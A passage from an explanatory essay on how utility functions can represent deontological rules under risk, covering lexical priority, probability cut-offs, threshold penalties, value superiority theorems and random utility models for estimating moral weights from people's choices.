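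Hyperreal numbers are another substitute. They extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and the usual rules of addition and multiplication apply to them. Let H be infinitely large, and let killing someone have a utility of −H and saving someone a utility of 1. The dash through the fog is then worth 5 − H/2, which is lower than any real number. Expected-value reasoning works as before, and risks of different sizes no longer tie. As long as the numbers of people are finite and the probabilities are ordinary real numbers, even ones as small as one in a billion, this gives the same order as the pairs. The two methods could differ if a probability were infinitely small, since a 1/H chance of killing someone would exactly cancel one rescue.

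### Decided by one in a billion

Lexical pairs and hyperreals therefore represent the prohibition consistently. The trouble is what they tell the captain to do.

| Course | Expected killings | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in harbour | 0 | 0 |
| Slow channel | 0.0000000005 | 1 |
| Fast channel | 0.000000001 | 1,000 |

Staying in harbour ranks highest, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing outweighs a thousand certain rescues. If she can't stay, she must take the slow channel and let 999 more people drown to reduce the risk of killing by half of one billionth. The number of lives saved matters only when two courses carry exactly the same risk of killing, so in practice her theory's clause about saving lives would almost never affect her choice.

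The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach implausibly fanatical. Surely we may drive a friend to the airport, even though we might hit a pedestrian on the way. Huemer points out that if all promises are binding whatever the consequences, anything we do might break one we have forgotten. If the rule forbids that risk instead of just telling us to minimize it, everything we do is wrong.

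The same thing happens when a good has priority instead of a prohibition. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be worse than losing any quantity of lesser goods. Huemer replies that nearly anyone would have some chance, usually minute, of producing a masterpiece if somebody paid for their training. If any such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

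An absolutist might keep the ban on all risk but restrict the prohibition to something people can be certain about. According to an absolute version of the doctrine of double effect, harming innocent people intentionally is always wrong, but harming them as a foreseen side effect can be permissible. The captain may not know whether she will hit a swimmer, but she presumably knows that she isn't trying to. Perhaps people have unconscious intentions, but we could say that only conscious ones count.

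Huemer's main objection concerns people we harm on purpose without being sure they are innocent. Suppose a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. He could claim that he did not intend to harm innocent people as such, since his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To condemn him, the doctrine has to forbid harming people he has good reason to believe are innocent. But then it has to specify how probable their innocence must be, which brings back the original problem.

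### Two skiers

Much of the debate has therefore been about a cut-off for the probability of violating the prohibition. Good enough consequences can justify an act below the cut-off, but nothing can justify one above it. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) argues against cut-offs with a case that the encyclopedia retells. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. Your theory tells you to shoot anyone who is knowingly trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids shooting someone who doesn't know what he is about to do. You don't know which description fits either skier.

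Suppose you may shoot a skier only if the probability that the skier is guilty is at least 0.95, and two skiers each have a 0.96 probability of being guilty, independently of each other. The theory permits each shot considered separately. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so if you shoot both, there is almost an 8% chance that you kill an innocent person. The theory therefore forbids shooting both.

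If the cut-off applies only to one act at a time, whether you may kill both skiers can depend on how many bullets you use, which is hard to believe. Killing both with a single bullet is one act with a risk of almost 8%, so the theory forbids it, even though it would let you use two bullets.

The argument relies on a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" are essential. Suppose that cutting either the red wire or the blue wire would defuse a bomb, but cutting both would set it off. The principle doesn't imply that you may cut both, because you may not cut the red wire if you are also going to cut the blue one.

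Anyone who defends a cut-off has to reject this principle, deny that each shot is permissible whether or not you fire the other, or deny that shooting both skiers is too risky. Hawley defended a version of the cut-off in 2008. In the same year, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch denied that shooting both skiers is too risky. They argued that we should count risks separately for each person whose rights we might violate. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being wrongfully killed, so on their view you may shoot both, with one bullet or two.

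Their reply works for the skiers, but not when two acts each expose the same person to an independent 4% risk. Under their reply, the number of people at risk also no longer matters. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it would take. Suppose he may not expose any innocent person to a risk above 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
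|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all fighters | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only shooting the brother exceeds the limit. If the alternative to shooting him is to destroy a city, the soldier must destroy it, although this is certain to kill a million innocent people. A defender could still prefer destroying the building to destroying the city because fewer people would die. But no number of deaths can make it permissible to shoot the brother, because the prohibition is absolute.

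Someone who denies that the shots are independent can apply the cut-off to a whole series of acts. You may then shoot either skier, but not both. Huemer shows that this approach fails for a criminal justice system, though it seems reasonable for two shots. Suppose the limit is 5% and courts convict only if there is no more than one chance in 20,000 that the defendant is innocent. The chance of at least one wrongful conviction would pass 5% after about a thousand convictions, and the courts would have to stop convicting. If the limit applies to each juror separately, one who has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty to convict in her next trial, while a new juror would need only 95%.

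### Where to put the limit

Critics also ask what could make one cut-off correct and a slightly different one incorrect. Tarsney tries to derive a cut-off from the order of the outcomes. In his example, he is unsure whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house this afternoon, and he has tickets for a big game. Keeping a promise to her would be the best outcome and breaking one the worst. If he made no promise, he would rather see the game than paint.

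Suppose he thinks he is as likely to have promised as not. The table gives the chance that each choice turns out at least as well as each possible outcome.

| Outcome | Chance of doing at least this well by painting | Chance of doing at least this well by going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Break a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Paint without having promised | 1 | 0.5 |
| See the game without having promised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
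| Keep a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach two of them. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and there seems to be little reason to choose the dominated option. If the probability that he promised falls to 0.4, the game becomes more likely to reach the third level, by 0.6 to 0.4, and painting no longer dominates. In the simplest cases, the cut-off is therefore one half. This reasoning uses only the order of the outcomes, so infinite utilities no longer make all risky acts tie.

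However, a threshold of one half seems far too lenient when someone's life is at stake. Dominance alone doesn't rule out a pleasant trip around the bay with a 49% chance of killing a swimmer. Tarsney also uses dominance to answer the skier argument, but he calls that answer "intuitively imperfect".

Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 to keep the lexical ranking but ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, agrees that this lets absolutist theories give enough guidance about risky choices. The captain may then take the fast channel, since a one-in-a-billion risk is too small to count. But the ranking is just as fanatical about risks above the cutoff. If we ignore probabilities below one in a million, a risk of two in a million still ranks above a risk of three in a million, even if the safer course saves a thousand fewer people.

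Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* raises another problem for ignoring small probabilities. Suppose a firefighter is deciding whether to burn off some undergrowth and may ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.01. A change in the weather could turn the burn into a catastrophe. If she treats the weather change as a single possibility, she may have to take it into account. But she could divide it into precise combinations of wind speed, direction and temperature until each has a probability below 0.01, and then ignore them all. Anyone who wants to neglect small probabilities therefore needs a privileged way of dividing up the possibilities.

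An ordinary utility function can produce a cut-off without ignoring any risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this idea to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and to Black (2020). They cap the utility of saving any number of lives and give killing an innocent person a disutility greater than the cap. In the encyclopedia's example, the cap is 100 and the disutility of a killing is 1,000. No number of rescues can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify any risk of killing below 10%. In general, the cut-off is the cap divided by the disutility of a killing. This is always above zero, so the function can satisfy the continuity axiom.

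Suppose saving n people has a utility of 100n/(n + 10), so that saving ten has a utility of 50 and saving twenty about 66.7. For each skier you shoot, the 4% risk of killing an innocent person lowers expected utility by 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. Shooting one skier is better than doing nothing, with an expected utility of 50 − 40 = 10, but shooting both is worse, at 66.7 − 80 = −13.3. You may therefore shoot one skier but not both, as was the case when we applied the cut-off to a series of acts. This doesn't violate Huemer's principle, because the second shot is no longer permissible after the first. The drawback of the approach is that saving the second group of ten adds only 16.7, because you have already saved ten others.

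The same function gives even stranger results with large numbers. Suppose a million people are in danger. The captain can save a thousand of them for certain, chosen by lot, or take a 99% chance of saving everyone and a 1% chance of saving no one. The first option has a utility of 99.01 and the second has an expected utility of just under 99, so by this function she should save the thousand. Yet each person would have a 0.1% chance of survival if she did that, and a 99% chance if she took the gamble. The encyclopedia mentions both the extreme caution near the upper limit and the possible conflict with what is better for every person.

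### Risk without multiplication

Utility functions multiply the disvalue of a violation by its probability, and even a cut-off requires comparing that probability with a number. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that people who believe in moral duties have no reason to calculate this way. Multiplication makes sense when the goal is to get as much of something as possible, such as money from an investment, but a rule against lying doesn't set a goal of minimizing lies. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that taking a 10% chance of lying is one tenth as disrespectful as lying.

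Tenenbaum accepts that risk matters. It is wrong to take a short cut across farmland in a truck if you can't see whether children are playing in front of you, and the presence of more children would not make it permissible. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away, you may have to take the short cut to deliver food to starving people. But he thinks a difference in risk can make acts different in kind. Killing someone, seriously endangering her and failing to guarantee her safety are different kinds of act, even though they lie on a continuous scale of risk.

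Tenenbaum also finds it plausible that a very small difference in risk cannot by itself make a wrong act permissible. Suppose you may defend yourself against an attacker but may not seriously endanger a bystander in doing so, and a bystander is running towards your line of fire. If it would be wrong to shoot, it would surely be wrong to shoot one millimetre to the side, although that makes you slightly less likely to hit her. Expected utility theory can't agree in every case, because continuity and the other axioms together imply an exact level of risk at which shooting and not shooting are equally good. Tenenbaum's principle conflicts with continuity because it never lets a slight change in risk alter the verdict, whereas the prohibition on all risk did so because the slightest risk of killing altered its verdict.

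The difficulty with Tenenbaum's principle is that small differences add up. Suppose you move your aim one millimetre at a time until the bystander is perfectly safe. If no single step makes shooting permissible, then shooting is still impermissible at the end. Tenenbaum suggests that in borderline cases there may be no definite answer, or that the answer may depend partly on which shots are available. He admits that any such solution has drawbacks. If the answer depends on which shots are available, the same shot may be permissible given one set of alternatives and wrong given another, so we may not be able to derive the verdicts from a single ranking.

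Tenenbaum's other main example involves two bays with three people drowning in each. You can reach only one bay, and your chance of arriving in time is 0.98 for the bay on the right and 0.97 for the other. He thinks you may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, and that the same holds with twenty people in each bay. The difference in expected lives saved is only 0.03 with three people in each bay and 0.2 with twenty. But with ten thousand it would be a hundred, and tossing a coin would be much harder to defend.

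### Multiplying without maximizing

Lazar believes in duties too, but he wants to keep multiplying by probabilities and give up the rule that we must choose the act with the highest total. In his deontological decision theory, we assess how strongly our reasons, which can be agent-relative, would support each act in each possible situation, multiply by the probability of the situation and add up the results.

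Lazar defends multiplying utilities by probabilities by pointing out that we can reach any verdict by changing either how much a probability counts or the utility it multiplies. He thinks changes made for moral reasons belong in the utility. For example, he holds that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is worse the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent. Since this concerns respect for the victim, Lazar would lower the utility of the killing rather than change how much the probability counts.

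Lazar's argument for requiring reasons to be comparable also depends on risk. He argues that if we can't compare killing someone with destroying a beautiful landscape, we can't compare a 1% chance of killing someone with destroying the landscape either. If the 1% chance mattered less, we could raise it until the two were about equal, and so work out how killing compares with destroying the landscape. Any tiny chance of killing someone would therefore leave us unable to decide. This seems too quick. If a broken promise is equivalent to anything from 3 to 30 units of pain, as in the earlier example, we can't compare it with 10 units. But a 1% chance of breaking it is equivalent to between 0.03 and 0.3 units, which is clearly less than 10. Lazar does allow reasons to be "roughly equal", and he might describe the promise and the 10 units that way.

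Lazar rejects maximizing because it leaves no room for optional sacrifices. He thinks we may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two, and may save our own child from one trolley when we could have saved ten strangers from another. But he thinks we may not divert a trolley from our child towards two strangers. On a single scale, saving ten would outweigh killing two, and saving our child would count for at least as much as saving ten, so diverting the trolley from our child should be permissible too. Lazar instead distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. One of his rules permits an act if every act with a higher expected total would either impose an unreasonable expected burden on the agent or be better only because it benefits her. A captain may then stay ashore if a rescue would probably drown her, even though the rescue has the higher total.

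An absolutist has to give up more than the maximizing rule. If killing has a finite weight and the good of saving lives has no upper limit, saving enough lives can justify even an act that is certain to kill. Tarsney complains that this loses most of what made theories of duty distinctive. Huemer, who rejects absolute priority altogether, recommends finite weights because they avoid the skier problem. If a violation has weight W, a risk p of committing it has weight p × W. Two shots that are each justified whatever happens to the other skier are then also justified together. Lazar leaves open how to judge a series of acts in general, and thinks the answer can depend on how the acts are connected.

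His treatment of the soldier also departs further from standard decision theory than the multiplication suggests. Suppose a killing has a disutility of K(1 + p), where p is the probability that the victim was innocent. A risk of 0.1 then counts for 0.1 × 1.1K = 0.11K and a risk of 0.9 for 0.9 × 1.9K = 1.71K, so nine times the risk counts about fifteen and a half times as much. In standard theory, the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was. Writing the risk into the outcome would avoid this problem, but it leads to the same difficulty as Ann's certainty of winning a fair toss. A judge would have to rank an impossible lottery, with a 10% chance of "killed an innocent person after taking a 90% risk" and no other chance of killing anyone.

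## Thresholds, limited trade-offs and the jumps they produce

Few people who accept a rule against killing would follow it whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the standard example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Kant endorsed the saying that we should do justice even if the world perishes. Threshold deontologists hold instead that a prohibition applies until the harm it would allow reaches some level, after which we may break it. The amended captain's rule has such a threshold, because it lets her run down a swimmer once 1,000 lives depend on it.

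### Two models of a threshold

The simplest function subtracts a finite penalty for each killing, so utility is the number of people the captain saves minus 1,000 for each person she kills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral uncertainty calls this kind of model natural for a rule that only 1,000 lives can override. Another model applies literally the idea that consequentialism takes over at the threshold. It subtracts the same penalty if she saves fewer than 1,000 people and no penalty if she saves 1,000 or more.

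| People saved by killing one swimmer | Utility with a finite penalty | Utility with a vanishing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | −2 | −2 |
| 999 | −1 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |

Staying in harbour scores 0, so both models forbid the killing if it would save 999 people and require it if it would save 1,001. At exactly 1,000, she may do either under the finite penalty but must kill under the vanishing penalty. With the finite penalty, each additional life saved raises the score of killing by one unit, even where the verdict changes. With the vanishing penalty, the thousandth life raises it by 1,001 units.

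The models differ on gambles. Suppose that running down the swimmer would give the captain an even chance of saving 1,600 people and an even chance of saving nobody. With the finite penalty, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1,600 − 1,000 = −200, so she should stay in harbour. With the vanishing penalty, it is 0.5 × 1,600 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = 300, so she should go.

We can test for the jump more directly with a case in which the captain will hit a swimmer whatever she does. Suppose she can save 999 other people for certain, or take a course that saves 1,000 with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. With the finite penalty, the risky course is better only if p is above 0.999, just as if she were counting lives. With the vanishing penalty, its expected utility is 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p), which exceeds the certain course's utility of −1 whenever p is above 0.4995. She should then accept an even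 chance of saving nobody for the sake of one more life. Hardly anyone who believes in a threshold would agree, so a threshold theory is better off without the jump.

The models also give different results for multiple killings. If the captain could save 1,500 people by killing two swimmers, the finite penalty gives 1,500 − 2,000 = −500 and forbids it, while the vanishing penalty gives 1,500 and requires it. Under the vanishing penalty, once one killing has saved 1,000 people, she should kill a second swimmer to save just one more person, or two more if we also count the swimmers' deaths as lives lost. According to the encyclopedia, threshold deontologists have not settled whether to reason as ordinary consequentialists beyond the threshold or to keep giving extra weight to what the agent does. The case of the second swimmer is a good reason to keep giving that extra weight.

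The finite penalty can also differ from one wrong to another. Stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby, so some philosophers favour a sliding scale of thresholds. The encyclopedia suggests, citing Sen, that such a theory may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. It treats this as a problem because threshold deontologists want their view to remain distinct from consequentialism. But such an equivalence would help if we only want a utility function that matches their verdicts.

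### Just below the threshold

*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) criticizes the version of this view that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defended. One objection is that any threshold seems arbitrary. If saving a thousand lives justifies torturing an innocent person, why wouldn't saving nine hundred, and why not require two thousand?

Anthony Ellis had made a similar objection in 1992. In his example, hijackers will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. Let Act 1 be murdering one person to save one, Act 2 murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. If Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, murder becomes right somewhere in between. Ellis thinks we cannot say where. In his view, a murder is wrong in itself while the case for saving the passengers depends on a goal, and these two considerations have no common measure.

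Alexander also describes cases in which a threshold leads to strange verdicts. Cook, who defends threshold deontology in a thesis, discusses three of them. All three assume that we may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages beside bombs in different places. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 people are now in danger, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook replies that the torture was justified because the whole process would save 100 people, so the police should continue. A finite penalty that grows with the amount of torture supports this conclusion. Suppose the police expect to need ten hours of torture, and each hour counts as much as ten lives. At the start, the 100 lives balance the ten hours. An hour later, 99 lives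 are at stake and the remaining nine hours count as only 90, so the case for continuing is now stronger.

In another case, the terrorist has only 99 hostages, one short of the threshold. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to bring the number in danger to 100, then torture the mother and save everyone. Cook answers that it was wrong to lure him. We don't need this answer with a finite penalty, provided we count deaths instead of rescues. If the police leave the man and the mother alone, 99 people die, which scores −99. If they lure him and torture her, nobody dies but the torture scores −100, the same as if they had tortured her without luring him, so they gain nothing by putting him in danger. With a vanishing penalty, his presence cancels the −100 and raises the score to 0.

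In the remaining case, the police hold the terrorist's brother and sister. They aren't sure that torturing one would be enough, so they torture both to save 100 hostages. The threshold allows one victim but not two, and Alexander asks which of the two the police have wronged. A finite penalty gives 100 − 200 = −100, so torturing both is wrong. This calculation doesn't show whose rights the police violated, but a function doesn't have to show that to represent verdicts on acts.

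In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, Moore replies that the threshold will look less like a foreign addition if we understand correctly why duties win below it. The most stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. The captain's obligation not to kill is more stringent than her obligation to save 999 people and less stringent than her obligation to save 1,001. This is close to a verbal description of a finite penalty, though Moore adds that we must explain stringency without presupposing the verdicts. Someone who sets the penalty at 1,000 instead of 900 still needs a reason, but so does anyone who weighs Abe's promise against a day with his brother.

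Moore compared a threshold to the top of a dam, which the rising water eventually spills over. Cook finds it mysterious that an exact threshold should make Act 49 wrong and Act 50 right, and proposes a range instead. For example, murder might be wrong up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that.

Maximizing a single function can't represent this range, just as it couldn't represent a sacrifice as both optional and better than doing nothing. But we can again use two functions, one with a penalty of 50 lives and one with a penalty of 100, and permit an act unless some alternative is better on both. Murdering one person to save 75 then scores 25 on one function and −25 on the other, while refraining scores 0 on both, so we may do either.

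The range has two boundaries instead of one. Cook would locate them by averaging people's considered judgements within each culture. Alexander has said that even if nearly everyone agreed on a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should decide the matter. Cook replies that threshold deontology is only meant to systematize common sense. That is a reasonable reply if we want to reproduce people's verdicts, but it does little to show whether they are right.

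### From death to a headache

If a killing carries only a finite penalty, saving enough lives can justify it. Many people accept this but deny that enough trivial benefits could justify a killing. They think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. In most comparisons, though, enough of the lesser good outweighs the greater one. You may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but enough extra days in Copenhagen would probably change your mind.

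Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two forms of the unusual kind of comparison. They define them for goods, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* restates them for harms. In the terms used here:

- Harm A *strongly outweighs* harm B if one case of A is worse than any number of cases of B.
- Harm A *weakly outweighs* harm B if some number of cases of A is worse than any number of cases of B.

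If A strongly outweighs B, it also weakly outweighs B, because if one A outweighs any number of Bs, then some number of As does. The judgement about headaches is that death strongly outweighs them.

A finite series of harms can run from death, through paralysis, the loss of a hand and a broken leg, to a mild headache, with enough harms in between that each is only slightly milder than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first harm in such a series weakly outweighs the last, then some harm in it weakly outweighs the next. They assume only that the ranking is complete and transitive.

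The proof works down the series.

- By assumption, some number of deaths is worse than any number of headaches. Call that number m. Here m can be 1.
- Either m deaths are worse than any number of cases of paralysis, or they are not. If they are, death weakly outweighs paralysis and we have found the break.
- If they are not, then by completeness some number of cases of paralysis is at least as bad as m deaths. By transitivity, that many cases of paralysis are worse than any number of headaches.
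- Paralysis therefore weakly outweighs headaches, and we can repeat the argument with paralysis at the head of the series.

The series is finite, so we must either find a break along the way or reach the harm just before the headache, which then weakly outweighs the headache.

We get a more drastic result if we add what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Weak Independence, which says that replacing one item in a collection of harms with something at least as bad never makes the collection better. (This differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.) Suppose no harm strongly outweighs the next. Then some number of cases of paralysis, say 1,000, is at least as bad as one death. By Weak Independence, we can replace each case of paralysis with some number of lost hands that is at least as bad, and so on. If there are ten steps from death to headaches and 1,000 cases are enough at each, then 1,000¹⁰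 (10³⁰) headaches are at least as bad as one death. Anyone who accepts Weak Independence but thinks no number of headaches is as bad as one death must therefore believe that one case of some harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one.

Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that starting from a more modest judgement doesn't help. Suppose someone thinks a hundred broken legs are worse than any number of headaches, but that 5,000 headaches are at least as bad as one broken leg. Weak Independence lets us replace the legs one at a time with 5,000 headaches each, without ever making the collection better. After a hundred replacements, we find that 500,000 headaches are at least as bad as a hundred broken legs, which contradicts the first judgement. Karsten Klint Jensen had proved the same result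 from a stronger condition and used it against the philosopher James Griffin. Griffin thought enough of a higher good could outrank any amount of a lower one, even though small amounts of the higher good could be outweighed and each addition of the lower good kept its full value.

### A ceiling on headaches

Weak Independence is the easiest assumption to give up, because a utility function can give each further headache less weight than the last. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with a deliberately artificial series of three objects, which we can treat as harms. Each further case of a harm adds half as much as the one before.

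| Harm | Badness of one case | Limit for any number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 4 |

One severe harm counts as 5, so it is worse than any number of mild ones, which always add up to less than 4. But no harm strongly outweighs the next one down. Three moderate harms add up to 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, which is more than one severe harm, and three mild harms add up to 3.5, which is more than one moderate harm. The weak breaks remain, as the theorem requires. For instance, two moderate harms add up to 4.5, which no number of mild ones can reach.

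For deaths and headaches we can use a smooth curve. Let each death have a disvalue of 100, and let n headaches together have a disvalue of

50(1 − e^(−n/k))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and k determines how quickly further headaches stop adding much. If k is a million, one headache has a disvalue of about 0.00005, a million have 31.6 and five million have 49.7. The total never reaches 50, so one death is always worse than any number of headaches. The total rises without jumps, and the continuity axiom holds because all the numbers are finite.

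Under this function, enough headaches can outweigh any risk of death below 50%. A 1% risk, for example, has an expected disvalue of 1, which the headaches exceed once n is more than about 0.02k, or roughly 20,200 if k is a million. Someone who believes only that no number of headaches is as bad as a death can accept this, and it fits how people behave when they drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Someone who thinks no number of headaches justifies *any* risk of death needs lexical priority, which brings back the difficulties with tiny risks.

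The ceiling has stranger effects when many choices are combined. Suppose a health service faces a hundred separate choices, and in each it can prevent either 20,300 headaches or an independent 1% risk of one death. In each choice the headaches are slightly worse, so the service should prevent them every time. But the total of 2.03 million headaches has a disvalue of only about 43, while the hundred risks amount to one expected death, with a disvalue of 100. If the service chooses a single policy for all hundred cases, it should therefore prevent the risks.

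We also have to decide which headaches to count. If ten million people will have headaches whatever we do, all the headaches we could add have a total disvalue of only about 0.002, so no number of them could outweigh even a 1 in 40,000 risk of death. It seems odd that a headache should matter so much less because strangers elsewhere have headaches too. We could count only the headaches that a choice affects, but then the answer would depend on whether we treat the health service's decisions as a hundred choices or one.

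The encyclopedia's entry on moral uncertainty also warns that bounded utilities encourage gambling near the lower limit. Suppose five million people are at risk of a headache. We can give headaches to 1.5 million of them, chosen by lottery, or toss a coin and give headaches to everyone or to no one. With such a bound, the lottery has a disvalue of 38.8 and the coin toss an expected disvalue of 24.8, so we should toss the coin, even though this raises each person's chance of a headache from 30% to 50%.

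The function covers only deaths and headaches, so we still have to add the harms between them. If deaths add up without limit and headaches do not, then somewhere in the series a harm without a ceiling comes just before a slightly milder harm that has one. Enough cases of the worse harm outweigh any number of the milder. We could avoid such an abrupt contrast by giving every harm a ceiling that falls a little at each step. If one harm has a ceiling of 1,000 and the next has 950, with k still a million for both, it takes about three million cases of the worse harm to outweigh any number of the milder. A break like that would never show up in ordinary life. This fits the conclusion of *Millian Superiorities* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) that some breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than people had suggested. However, deaths would then have a ceiling too, so a further death would be almost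 negligible once enough people had died.

### What to give up

Someone who keeps Weak Independence can accept the strong break, on which one person suffering a certain degree of pain is worse than any number of people suffering a barely milder pain. This is hard to believe, and representing it requires lexical pairs if milder pains also add up at full value. Even a weak break is implausible for some values. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it counterintuitive that enough pleasures of one intensity could be better than any number of slightly weaker ones. They think small worsenings could more plausibly lead to something radically worse if welfare includes things besides pleasure, such as achievements.

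Accepting the trade-off is simpler. If headaches add up at a fixed rate, enough of them are worse than a death, and an ordinary additive utility function represents this without any break. This conflicts with the judgement we started from, but the number of headaches may be a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and our intuitions about such numbers are probably unreliable. Attitudes to risk also give the trade-off some support. According to the encyclopedia, reasonable people accept slightly greater risks of a fatal accident for small benefits, such as saving half an hour by cycling to the shops instead of walking. If everyone may impose similar risks on others for similar benefits, a few people will almost certainly suffer catastrophic harm while many gain a little. Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, disagree about whether to judge it by each person's prospects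 beforehand or by what happens to the unlucky few. Only the first standard clearly favours the trade-off.

Others say that the boundary is vague. Perhaps no particular harm in the series is definitely the last one too bad for any number of headaches to outweigh. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* examines arguments from series of small steps using degrees of truth, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. In some many-valued logics, small losses of truth add up. If each of a hundred steps relies on a premise that is 0.99 true, every step seems acceptable because its premise is almost completely true, but the conclusion can be completely false.

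Vagueness is harder to build into a utility function, because a function assigns exact numbers. We could use a set of functions that put the break in different places, as we did with the two penalties for Cook's range, but each function would still have a break. If we instead treat the harms near the boundary as incomparable, completeness fails, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a similar result without it. If for some number of deaths no number of headaches is worse, then somewhere in the series there is a harm such that, for some number of it, no number of the next harm is worse. In a parallel debate about which beings have moral status, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the reply that thresholds are merely vague and argues that the change at a threshold is moderate rather than radical. A ceiling that falls slowly from one harm to the next also has the advantage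 of keeping each change moderate.

The philosopher Larry Temkin, who in 1996 published one of the early arguments from a series of small steps, questions transitivity instead. He can then say that enough cases of each harm are worse than one case of the harm before it, yet deny that any number of headaches is worse than a death. This keeps every judgement that seemed plausible on its own. But the ranking then runs in a circle, from one death through ever larger numbers of milder harms to an enormous number of headaches and back to the death, and no utility function can represent a cyclic ranking.

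Temkin (2001) also applied a series of small steps to risk, using outcomes that each seem only slightly worse than the one before, although the last is much worse than the first. Continuity looks harmless here, since we would accept a small enough risk of something slightly worse for the sake of something slightly better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, find a fatal flaw in his proof that continuity in these easy cases leads to inconsistency, and supply a better proof. They suspect that the mistake is to assume continuity even in these cases. If they are right, there may be two neighbouring outcomes where no risk of the worse one, however small, is acceptable. A single real-valued utility function can't represent that either, but lexical lists of numbers can, provided the ranking is still transitive.

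## Estimating a utility function from a person's moral judgements

In the examples so far, whoever wrote the utility function also chose its numbers, such as a penalty of 1,000 lives for a killing. Psychologists and economists instead estimate such numbers from people's answers. They choose some features that might matter, such as how many people die and whether the agent pushes someone, and give each feature an unknown weight. They ask people to choose between pairs of options, then use a computer to find the weights that best fit the answers. Finally, they check whether those weights predict answers they didn't use to find them.

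A model can only give weight to the features it includes. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewers first asked each participant which features of patients should count. They then picked two of those features and made up two patients who differed only in those, with one feature favouring each patient. Surveys with thousands of participants, by contrast, usually have to use the same features for everyone.

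### Utility with a random part

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found by repeating kidney comparisons over ten sessions. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because the option with the higher number wins every time. A random utility model adds an unpredictable amount to each option:

U(A) = v(A) + ε(A)

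Here v(A) is the sum of the weights of option A's features, and ε(A) is a random amount that varies between occasions. The person chooses whichever option has the higher total of v and ε on that occasion. The random term covers slips and changes of mind, as well as anything relevant that the features leave out.

The economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1973 that if the random amounts are independent and follow a certain bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

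P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))))

This is the logit formula. If the two options have equal values, it gives 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of four gives 98%.

The formula is Luce's with e^v in place of his utilities, so it can also make a slight advantage that nearly everyone notices, like the blanket in the lifeboat, look like a large difference in value.

The ratios between weights are easier to interpret than the weights' absolute sizes. Suppose one person's weights are 1 for each life and −5 for pushing someone, while another's are 0.1 and −0.5. Both treat a push as equivalent to five lives, but the second person is much less consistent. Given a choice between saving five people and saving one, the first chooses the five 98% of the time and the second only 60%. We can't tell from the model whether the second person cares less about lives or just answers carelessly.

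### The trolley and the footbridge

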